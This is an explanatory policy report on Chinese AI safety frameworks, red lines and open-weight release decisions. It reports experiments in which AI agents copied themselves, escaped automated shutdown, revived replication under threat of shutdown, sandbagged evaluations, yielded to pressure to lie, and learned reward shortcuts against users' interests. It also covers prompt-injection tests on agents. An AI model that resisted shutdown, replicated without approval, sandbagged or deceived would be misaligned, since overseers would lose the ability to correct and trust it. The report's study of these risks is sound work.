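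*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had set out a version of the yellow line that closely follows the early-warning thresholds the Venice signatories had proposed three months earlier. The paper's title refers to a graph on which safety and capability rise together.

A red line in the framework describes harm in the world. One of the biological red lines in the first edition, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To set the yellow lines, assessors work out concrete scenarios that could lead to such an outcome. They consider three things together:

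- the deployment environment, meaning where the model runs, what it can reach and who is watching;
- the threat source, which may be a criminal, an operator's mistake or the model's own misaligned behaviour;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do that makes the scenario possible.

For self-replication, the ability to install a working copy would be an enabling capability. The environment would include a server with weak access controls, and the threat source might be a person who orders the copying or an agent that starts it unasked. The ability alone would not be enough for the scenario to occur.

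The assessors then place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers may deploy a green-zone model routinely while continuing to monitor it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, developers are to suspend its development, deployment or both until the risk falls.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which accompanies the second edition as guidance, adds a fourth consideration, societal resilience. A model crosses a threshold when the other three together exceed what a society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with good cyber defences but not in one without them.

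They recommend judging all four together, not separately. That is sensible because the dangers depend on one another, but it makes a verdict hard to check. Two careful assessors could choose different zones from the same test scores, and recalculating wouldn't show which of them was wrong. Western companies' frameworks have a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as varying in their risk tiers, thresholds and safety margins, although several developers added sections on autonomous replication in 2025.

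### The laboratory's verdicts and its replication tests

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) contains the first set of verdicts on whether models cross the red lines. It covers 18 models, 13 of them open-weight, and eight of those 13 came from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

| Risk | Verdict in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Self-replication; strategic deception | Most models green, certain reasoning models yellow |
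| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |

To test replication, the laboratory put an agent in charge of a service running on a computer cluster and asked it to keep the workload balanced, without telling it to copy itself. The task might lead the agent to start more instances of itself. Larger models in the same family were more likely to do so, but some highly capable models stayed within their limits, so capability alone didn't determine whether a model replicated. In variations, a threat of shutdown could bring back an agent's intention to replicate even when its instructions prohibited it. These results are more direct evidence about copying without approval than the Fudan success rates are.

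The newest edition of the technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has a harsher version of the test. The operators tell the agent to keep its service available, while an automatic process keeps shutting down instances to save resources. The researchers recorded whether the agent started at least one new instance, and whether it set up a separate deployment that the process wouldn't shut down, which they call an escape.

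Of 21 model variants, 18 started a new instance at least once and seven escaped at least once. Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest escape rate, 70%. The only open-weight models that escaped were DeepSeek V3, at a rate of 50%, and Qwen3-32B, at a rate of 10% when its step-by-step reasoning was off.

Both groups tested the three models below, so their results are directly comparable. The Fudan rate for Qwen2.5-32B comes from the follow-up paper, and the other two Fudan rates come from the first paper.

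| Model | Fudan: made a working copy when told to | Shanghai: started a new instance | Shanghai: escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 3.1 70B produced a full copy of itself in half of the Fudan trials. In the Shanghai runs it never got a new instance running, although it detected the shutdowns every time and tried to counter them. The drop probably comes from the change of setting, since the Shanghai agent had to manage a cluster and nobody had told it that copying itself was the solution. A model's replication rate therefore depends heavily on the test setting, and neither test measures the rate in the outside world.

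The Shanghai test also leaves it unclear whether the agent acted without approval. An operator who asks for an uninterrupted service might be pleased that the agent moved it somewhere safer. Liu and colleagues score the escape as completing the task, so the same act counts as both good work and a danger sign. Excessive copying is easier to call unwanted. DeepSeek V3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each exceeded three instances in 80% of runs, although Gemini escaped in only 20%.

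For the 2026 edition, the researchers tested the cyberattack and persuasion skills of recent models such as Kimi K2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, but the 21 variants in the replication test come from the 2025 edition. They stopped evaluating on 31 January 2026, well before the release of GLM-5.2 or of Kimi K3, which British and American government testers later examined. The overview table no longer has a column for risk zones, and the researchers conclude only that current risks are "manageable". They don't say there whether DeepSeek V3's 50% escape rate puts it above the yellow line.

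### Deception and AI research

The laboratory's test closest to the Beijing red line on deception looks at sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose in an evaluation. Its researchers measured each model's normal score on a knowledge test, then told the model to aim for a particular lower score. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at hitting the target. A model that can hide its ability could pass a safety test it ought to fail.

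These models underperformed because they were asked to, so the experiment is open to the same objection as Fudan's. In a separate test of honesty, researchers first established what a model treated as true and then pressured it to say something else. Liu and colleagues report that about 83% yielded and that larger models are not necessarily more honest. The laboratory still placed most models in the green zone for deception. Because the Beijing list is about ability, a literal reading of it might have led to a stricter rating.

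The 2026 experiments on deception matter more for open weights. When researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models, three of them Chinese, on answers containing mistakes in mathematics, programming or medicine, the models became more dishonest on unrelated subjects. Subtle errors often did as much damage as severe ones, and contaminating 1% to 5% of the training data was enough to produce the effect. Removing bad examples only partly helped. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on carelessly checked records could therefore unintentionally make it less honest, and the original developer would have no way of finding out.

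The green verdict on AI research and development is limited evidence about the red lines. The Beijing list forbids unapproved self-improvement, but the laboratory's 2025 test checked whether a model appears to pursue its developers' objective while secretly optimising for another. This is a serious danger, but a model could be free of it and still be able to train a better version of itself.

For the 2026 edition, Liu and colleagues studied agents that change as they store memories and collect tools. Many agents learned shortcuts that earned them good ratings but went against the interests of the people they were serving, and they reused unsafe tools they had made. Safety reminders in the instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

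In a more encouraging experiment, agents built with OpenClaw, a popular agent program, read posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the file that describes their own character. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four open-weight models and attacked them with hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded less often than before, with the success rate for Qwen3-32B falling from 53% to 33%. The researchers think this may be because the forum had unusually many posts about safety and attacks, so a different forum might have had the opposite effect. Rewriting a character file is also a much smaller step than designing a stronger model.

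### What counts as crossing a line

The two programmes disagree mostly about the meaning of a red line. The Fudan researchers treat self-replication as the line, so a system that can make a working copy of itself has crossed it. The Shanghai laboratory reserves the term for an unacceptable outcome, and asks whether a model's ability, together with a realistic threat and setting, could bring it about. Both can be right about Qwen2.5-72B, because it can copy itself when told to on a prepared machine, but neither set of results suggests that it could spread across the internet while people tried to stop it.

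Fudan's reading is closer to the Beijing text, under which the ability alone crosses the red line, and it gives the earliest warning. But a government that applied it strictly would have to ban a 2024 model that runs on a personal computer, even though copying software is harmless in itself and routine for administrators. The signatories wanted to prevent a population of systems that nobody can shut down, and the ability to start one copy is a small part of what such a population would require.

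The Shanghai reading avoids this false alarm, but its warning may come too late, because a developer that waits for evidence of the whole path to harm may have published the weights by the time that evidence appears. The yellow line is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if the tests reveal most of what a model can do. Liu and colleagues concede that their tests may not, and that determined attackers might get more out of the models than the tests did.

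Open release also removes much of the difference between the two approaches. Once a developer can no longer choose a model's users or settings, capability is the only one of the three original considerations that still varies much between models. Tse and colleagues partly support this conclusion. They argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a malicious-use threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and that assessors should judge it by the most capability a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning.

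### The framework's advice on publishing weights

Tse and colleagues wrote their release guidance for developers that publish models near the frontier. Five of the eight contributors work at Concordia AI, whose head, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement. The other three work at Zhipu, which sells and publishes such models.

Under the rules, a developer should release weights in full only if the risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for versions that others may make from it, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones. For a model in the yellow zone, the authors recommend a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or a hosted service while the developer evaluates whether to publish. They cite GLM-5.3, which Zhipu gave to selected security partners before publishing the weights. A developer should not publish a model in the red zone. If assessors move a model into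 the red zone after its release, only hosting sites and others downstream can still take measures.

Before release, the developer should attack its own safeguards by fine-tuning and editing the model, then compare the result with what is already available elsewhere. A model that only repeats cheap and accessible capabilities adds little risk. Models beyond the closed frontier need the most scrutiny, models level with it need standard tests, and those "well below" it need only light measures. The paper doesn't define "well below" in months or points. This matters a great deal because Epoch AI puts the average lag behind the frontier at about four months. The paper also warns that small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks harmless.

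The authors deliberately left loss of control off their list of risks because, they say, there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. However, they also advise suspending the release of any model that crosses one of the second edition's red lines, which include loss of control.

The Fudan papers challenge that reasoning by showing how published weights make a difference. A copy of an open-weight system can keep running whatever its developer decides, unlike a copy of an agent built on a closed model. Tse and colleagues could answer that these were prepared experiments showing what is possible, and that nobody has compared how often open and closed systems escape in practice. The Shanghai replication results give them some support, since the closed models escaped more often than most of the open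 ones. But those results only cover behaviour before anyone tries to intervene, and leave out the recovery afterwards, which is harder with published weights.

The 2026 guidance advises a restricted or staged release for models in the yellow zone. In July 2025 the laboratory had put most of the 18 models it tested in that zone for persuasion. Only five of the 18 were closed, so several of the yellow ones must have been open-weight models that anyone could already download. A developer that followed the guidance literally would have had to hold back some quite ordinary models, although the thresholds may have changed between the two editions.

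The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the weights of its own InternLM models. This is consistent with its framework, which allows full release in the green zone. The three InternLM models in Pan and colleagues' copying experiments were fairly small, with at most 20 billion parameters. But the laboratory's 2025 and 2026 reports list no InternLM models among those evaluated, so they don't show which zone it would assign to its own releases.

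## State texts that endorse both open source and human control

The Shanghai framework is advice from a laboratory and a consultancy. Chinese officials have their own list of AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework, and have issued a new version every September since 2024. The first version listed self-replicating AI as a risk and recommended sharing AI technology on open-source terms. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for both open source and human control in one speech. These texts cover both aims at length but give developers very little guidance on what to do when releasing a particular model would promote open source but weaken human control.

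### The first Framework, September 2024

In 2024, TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the first version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which divides risks into two groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as poisoned training data or a backdoor in a software tool. Application risks come from its use and range from fake news to help with designing weapons. The framework matches each risk with technical countermeasures and wider governance measures, and includes advice for developers, service providers and users.

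Runaway AI is the last risk on the list, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and childbirth. The document describes a future AI that acquires outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts "to seize control from humans". As a technical countermeasure, it requires efficient emergency controls for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. These controls would not help much against an agent that had copied itself to rented servers outside those sectors.

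This document appeared six months after the Beijing red lines and contains counterparts to four of the five: self-replication, power seeking, weapons design and automated cyberattacks. It omits the fifth, models that deceive their makers. The overlap is consistent with Zhang Ya-Qin's claim that China's government had used the dialogue statements as a reference, but doesn't prove it, because researchers in many countries were discussing the same dangers by then. The document instead cites Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as its origin. It also lists the four dangers as risks to manage, whereas the scientists wanted to forbid them.

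Version 1.0 recommends open source as a way to make the supply chain more secure. The drafters want China to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms" and develop chips, frameworks and software jointly. They worry that foreign governments will use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools, so control here means independence from suppliers.

The one danger the drafters saw in shared models is that a security flaw in a foundation model may carry over to models that others fine-tune from it. But their countermeasures are to protect a running model from tampering and to stop it from mishandling personal data, and neither affects the decision to publish a model.

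Version 1.0 doesn't limit the publication of weights as such, but two other provisions come closer to doing so. The first calls for the authorities to register AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, but it gives no number and doesn't make registration a condition of release. The second calls for companies that provide models abroad to comply with export controls. It doesn't specify whether posting weights on an American website counts as providing a model abroad, a question that became more pressing when officials drafted export rules for advanced models in 2026.

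Some of the advice only makes sense for a hosted product. Service providers should reserve the right to cut off customers who misuse a system, for example, and developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. One measure that does suit open weights is keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training data, which is close to what the London signatories recommended for open-weight models a year and a half later.

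### Version 2.0 and the risks of open-source models

TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre issued version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, guided the work. The acknowledgements in version 2.0 also name universities, research laboratories and companies, including Huawei and Alibaba. Alibaba, China's largest publisher of open-weight models, therefore helped to prepare a document on the risks of such models.

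The Framework is not binding. The regulator calls it a technical document of the standards committee in the official notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. But it can lead to rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Sheehan and Singer conclude from this record that the Framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, although officials also publish it in English.

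The new version adds a third category of risk, for effects on society such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies, and a stronger passage on runaway AI. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article (Jiang, 2025), reports that the drafters think it "cannot be excluded" that AI will make sudden leaps in intelligence. They repeat the earlier list, which includes acquiring resources, self-replicating and seeking power, and warn of AI "vying with humanity for control".

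Preventing loss of control is now one of the document's governing principles. Its appendix on trustworthy AI calls for a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" to halt a system at once. Once a model has been downloaded, only whoever runs it could use such controls.

Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. In the preface, the drafters explain that they wrote it because developers had published small but capable models, which made AI much easier to deploy. They warn that flaws in an open base model can spread through everything people build on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

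According to Sheehan and Singer, the technical countermeasure for both risks is just to strengthen assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. They find this unsatisfying. It addresses the accidental spread of flaws but not criminal misuse, since a criminal who fine-tunes a model for fraud isn't passing on a flaw by accident. It also doesn't limit publication, because a developer could assess a model, find flaws and publish it anyway.

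The drafters devoted a principle and part of an appendix to loss of control, but the two open-source risks they discussed were defects and crime. Tse and colleagues separated the two topics in much the same way the following year.

### How the grading scheme treats a downloaded model

Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European office that monitors Chinese standards, lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Assessors are to consider how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

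A developer about to publish a model knows only the first of these. The same download might help a student do homework and a power company run its grid, and those uses would belong at different levels. Regulators of electricity or hospitals can use the scheme to decide how careful their own sector should be, but it does not give the weights a single grade that a developer could use to decide whether to release them.

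The follow-up work also focuses on use. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard, whose title, as given by SESEC, refers to AI applications. Unless the drafters also tell assessors to assume thorough fine-tuning, as Tse and colleagues do, the TC260 scheme will identify a dangerous open-weight model only after someone has used it dangerously.

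### Version 3.0

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, again with guidance from the cyberspace regulator. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of that development will go beyond human foresight and control. In 2024, TC260 had treated this kind of danger as a future one.

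The drafters devote about nine of the 48 Chinese pages to a framework for managing AI agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares it to a company's personnel rules. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves its high-risk actions. An operator who retires an agent must revoke its credentials and stop any processes it has left running. This is a practical way to prevent leftover copies if the operator knows where they all are. The drafters also discuss real cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down, a danger missing from version 1.0 of the Framework.

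The official comments on open source concern the components that Chinese organisations adopt. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical centre under the regulator, told state media that China lacks regular professional testing for backdoors in open-source components. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes him alongside an official who wants to combine companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Regulators could choose to use such a system to test a model before its developer publishes it.

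The table of contents has no heading on open source or weights, and none of these three accounts mentions a limit on publication. They are short descriptions of a long document, so they may omit a clause on the subject. But a general ban or a licensing requirement would have been important news for the industry, and it would be strange for all three to leave it out.

### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

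Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech built around four "observations". The Wire China noted that the speech came a day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Three passages in the official English text, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), relate to open models and control.

| Place in the speech | Xi's words | Subject of the surrounding sentences |
|---|---|---|
| First observation | "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" | Economic growth, innovation and the upgrading of industry |
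| Second observation | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | Laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and malicious use |
| Closing remarks | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | The "staggering speed" of AI and the need for precise oversight |

Xi did not explicitly connect the first passage to the other two. He did not mention model weights or ask whether a model that anyone can download stays under human control. The sentences around the second and third passages mention early warning and emergency response, which have little to do with chip supplies, so "control" there fairly clearly includes control over AI itself. But the second observation ends by objecting to "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions.

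In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments from China specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies distinguishes between two terms Xi used: the familiar and ambiguous "controllable" (可控) and the more specific "loss of control" (失控). She knows of no earlier occasion when he applied the second to AI, though in January he had used it about future technologies in general. She still doubts that China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the way that the international safety community does.

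Arcesati sees Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary" risks as one possible sign of such a worry, because inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. The Framework also uses these terms for two of its risk categories, so Xi may only have been using the regulator's vocabulary. Two months later, version 3.0 of the Framework opened its preface with Xi's description of new technologies, almost word for word, and took the title of his second observation, on risk awareness and controllability, as its guiding principle. It did not use his line on open source in either way.

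On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, cited DeepSeek's and Moonshot's trillion-parameter open models as evidence of China's progress, and said that Chinese models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide. He also promised faster work on an AI law and a "dynamic balance" between development and security, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), the weekly bulletin of the state engineering centre 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. Each agency acknowledged both aims but put first the one that matches its own job.

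The Chinese Foreign Ministry's English summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the passages on open source and human control but omits the line about forestalling loss of control. This is modest evidence that the line wasn't meant mainly for foreign listeners. If it had been, the ministry would have had little reason to leave it out, although a summary has to omit something. The ministry didn't avoid the subject afterwards. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesman in September calling for safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control".

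Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, one of the specialists in DigiChina's forum, thought that Beijing was not ready to abandon open source, but she expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another specialist in the forum, noted that safety was now prominent, whereas leaders used to mention it in passing near the end of a speech. She suggested that officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, but can no longer do so.

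### Development and security, in equal measure

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the pairing of open source and human control to a 2014 statement by Xi that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, also finds the phrase "open source and openness" in China's 2017 national AI plan. Its drafters were thinking of shared software and technology across many industries, because large language models did not exist yet. When Xi used the phrase in 2026, most listeners took it to include open weights, but he was repeating existing policy language, not announcing a new decision about them.

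Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the state gives "equal emphasis" to development and security. The first Framework opens with the same words. Its next two principles are to prioritise innovation and to treat the prevention of safety risks as "the starting point and ultimate goal". Version 3.0 keeps all of this. Officials could cite the opening page to justify either approving or stopping a release.

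Opening the World AI Conference in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, said that how to find the balance "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society", SpaceDaily reported. Webster reached a similar view a year later. He thinks the government supports open models and insists on control, but has not decided exactly how to combine the two.

Sheehan and Singer argue that in 2025 Beijing was giving development more weight in both its rhetoric and its practice. The releases support them, at least for open models. According to Webster, the government could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not think that publishing them carried an unacceptable risk. That inference is strongest if someone in government assessed the models before release. If nobody did, the releases are better evidence of a lack of procedure than of how officials weigh the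 risks.

### Open models as an offer to developing countries

A second argument for openness comes from diplomacy. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at the conference in July 2025, opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The Venice statement has similar wording, but its signatories called AI *safety* a global public good. Keeping a model closed can seem selfish if the technology is the public good, but publishing a dangerous model damages something everyone shares if that good is safety.

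Li Qiang proposed a Chinese-led international body for AI on the day the plan was released. It became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, where its founding members signed the agreement in July 2026. Geopolitechs had predicted in 2025 that the new body would replace the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's main organization for AI safety work abroad. Xi called WAICO an answer to "the call of the Global South" and described it as promoting both development and governance, but he did not mention any power to test models or object to a release.

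China also published a cooperation plan at the 2026 conference. The National Engineering Research Center for Industrial Control System Information Security Technology lists the plan's eight actions, which include sharing an open-source ecosystem and, separately, cooperating on safety governance. Xi's promises in his speech were more specific and did not include models. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

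Beijing uses Chinese companies' open models to argue for its vision of global governance. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) describes "open source" and "inclusive AI" as central to that argument. Schaefer thinks the popularity of these models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, especially while cheap American alternatives are scarce. She is not convinced WAICO will succeed and is waiting to see whether a broader range of countries joins.

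Open weights appeal to governments with no advanced AI company of their own partly because nobody can take the weights back. That same feature worried the scientists in London. If China began to hold back its best models, it would reduce the danger they described, but its offer to poorer countries would also look more like the American one.

### Whose control

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, takes "control" in the Framework to mean human control over machines. In a commentary on the regulator's website, which Jiang quotes, he called version 2.0 a "major leap" because its core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He wrote that it protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also stressed runaway risks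 to human survival. Because the regulator published Wang's commentary, it is good evidence of how officials wanted people to understand the Framework, but weaker evidence of how they will apply it.

Sheehan and Singer read "control" as also referring to the Communist Party's own control. They describe one of the party's fears as AI escaping human control, and "therefore the party's". They point out that China's binding AI rules so far have aimed mainly to control politically sensitive content. Webster credits Sheehan with a similar point, that "control" in Xi's speech covers more than an AI system going rogue. He agrees, but adds that Xi would certainly also want to avoid the disasters that safety researchers fear.

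An agent copying itself across Chinese servers and resisting removal would be a loss of control on any of these readings. The readings differ when a model follows its user's instructions. For example, a newspaper abroad could download a Chinese model, remove its political refusals and use it to write about the party's leaders. People would control the model in Wang's sense because it would follow the newspaper's instructions, but the party would not control it.

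Versions 1.0 and 2.0 support a broad reading of "loss of control". Version 1.0 uses the phrase for loss of control in AI systems for traffic or energy, caused by careless use or an outside attack. Version 2.0 uses it for the proliferation of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which extremists might obtain through AI. The passage about AI competing with humanity adds to these uses.

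The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote little about AI escaping human control in an article of September 2026. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises the six main AI risks he identified, and loss of control is not among them. Political security comes first, followed by cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies, disruption to social governance and changes in warfare. Chen lists "closed-source ecosystems" among the means by which certain countries hold back others, so he treats openness partly as a defence against a security threat.

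OhmyNews concludes from the Framework that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while China fears technology escaping the order of state and society. Its main evidence is that version 3.0 lists foreign export controls as an inherent risk of AI. But the 2024 version already listed them, so the entry reflects a lasting worry about supply and doesn't show that concern about runaway AI has declined.

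Other officials have become quite specific about runaway systems. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* quotes Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, who in September 2026 called for particular vigilance over advanced models that bypass test environments and attack real systems outside them. This remark is hard to read as being about censorship or chips. The broad reading fits the documents as a whole better than Wang Yingchun's, but in two years human control over machines has grown from one line under ethics to a main subject of the Framework.

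### Where the texts set rules

China's binding rules mostly apply to service providers. Webster describes the regulation of generative AI services hosted in China as unusually well developed, particularly on political censorship and monitoring. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and SAC, has set out basic safety requirements for such services since November 2025. Its translators at Georgetown University thought it unclear how far the stricter measures could be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

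Officials have gone furthest in turning principles into procedures for AI agents. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to Outlook India, developers must improve their ability to detect an agent's improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from it. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say. In July the national standards authority approved work on a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI believes will be the first of its kind in the world.

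On publishing weights, these texts set only the general aims of encouraging open source, assessing how flaws spread, and keeping AI under human control. The planned agent standard may not add specific rules for this, since its title, *Basic Requirements for the Safety of Agent Applications* in English, suggests that it will govern finished products. A published model becomes an agent only when someone connects it to a scaffold and gives it a task, and the developer may not know who that person is.

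## Firms whose leaders signed: Zhipu, StepFun and ByteDance

The Chinese state texts leave the decision to publish a model's weights largely to its developer. At three large developers, a senior figure has signed one of the dialogue statements. Zhipu and StepFun publish open-weight models, while ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Zhipu is the most useful case because its chief executive and chief scientist both signed, the company made its own safety promises, and outsiders have tested its models closely.

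### Zhipu's signatures came before its open flagship

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019. In January 2026, it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listing in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $7 billion. By mid-July, investors valued it at $65 billion. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which is small for a company with that valuation.

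Zhipu's Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and his colleague Tang Jie signed the Venice statement that September. Zhipu's flagship model was closed when they signed. The company turned to open weights after DeepSeek released R1, hoping to gain fame, revenue and American customers' trust. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," its product director, Li Zixuan, said in an interview that Cheung and Wang cite.

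Zhipu had no open flagship when its leaders signed, so they can't have signed to defend one. Opening one later made the statements' demands harder to meet, but it didn't necessarily break the leaders' word. Li didn't suggest that this affected the decision, although he was talking about business and the interviewer may not have raised it.

### What Zhipu promised in Seoul

Zhipu had also made a promise as a company. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, it and 15 other AI developers agreed to the voluntary terms in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, though the organisers had approached others. By February 2025, more Chinese companies had joined, including MiniMax (MLex,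 2025).

Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to check before deployment how close a model came to them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. It would explain all this in a published safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four months after Seoul, the Venice signatories asked for something similar, but they wanted independent auditors to check developers' claims, while under the Seoul text companies can decide how far to involve outsiders.

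The Seoul text mentions model weights twice, both times as something to protect before release. It has no clause on publishing them. Meta and Mistral, two Western publishers of open-weight models, also signed it. Its general duties still apply to open release, including the duty to consider foreseeable misuse, and anyone who publishes weights can foresee that some users will remove the model's refusals.

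Zhipu could argue that the commitments have never covered its models. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", defined as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. But Zhipu tells customers that GLM-5.2 falls between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, so it would have to describe the model quite differently to regulators.

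### The Chinese industry's version

In December 2024 Zhipu and 16 other companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Zhipu was the only company among the first signatories of both these and the Seoul commitments. The two texts are so similar that Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, but they differ on when a company has to stop.

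| | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese alliance, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If a model exceeds them | No development or deployment unless safeguards reduce the risk | A process for mitigation, with no duty to stop |
| Testing | Before deployment, with outside evaluations where appropriate | Simulated attacks by experts before a release or update |
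| Disclosure | A safety framework by February 2025 | Safety measures and known risks, with no deadline |
| Open source | Not mentioned | "Appropriate safety measures" |

Only the Chinese text has a line on open source, and it requires very little, since "appropriate" could mean anything from a warning in the documentation to a decision not to publish. Singer suggests that the authors avoided red lines because the government wanted AI to strengthen the economy and, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, was wary of seeming to overregulate AI.

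The Chinese commitments may still matter more to Zhipu. The industry ministry guides the alliance, and Singer points out that an earlier alliance pledge laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company that ignores such a promise risks annoying the officials who will write the next regulation. The British and Korean governments have little power over a Chinese company.

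The alliance's text also touches on loss of control, calling for companies to study "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as AI agents. That phrase is missing from its successor, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which instead calls for companies to assess how people might abuse frontier systems. The association released the new text in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day after the dialogue meeting there ended. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology led the work, and two of its staff had signed the Shanghai statement on AI deception. The drafters may only have been condensing the old text, but industry's promises shifted toward misuse just as the scientists were warning that systems were already undermining human control.

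### The missing safety framework

Zhipu missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. It still had not published one by July 2026, about 17 months after the Paris summit, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, had seven experts grade nine AI companies. Zhipu's overall grade fell to a D-, from a D the previous winter, and it received Fs for risk assessment and for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. It still ranked fifth, just ahead of Alibaba.

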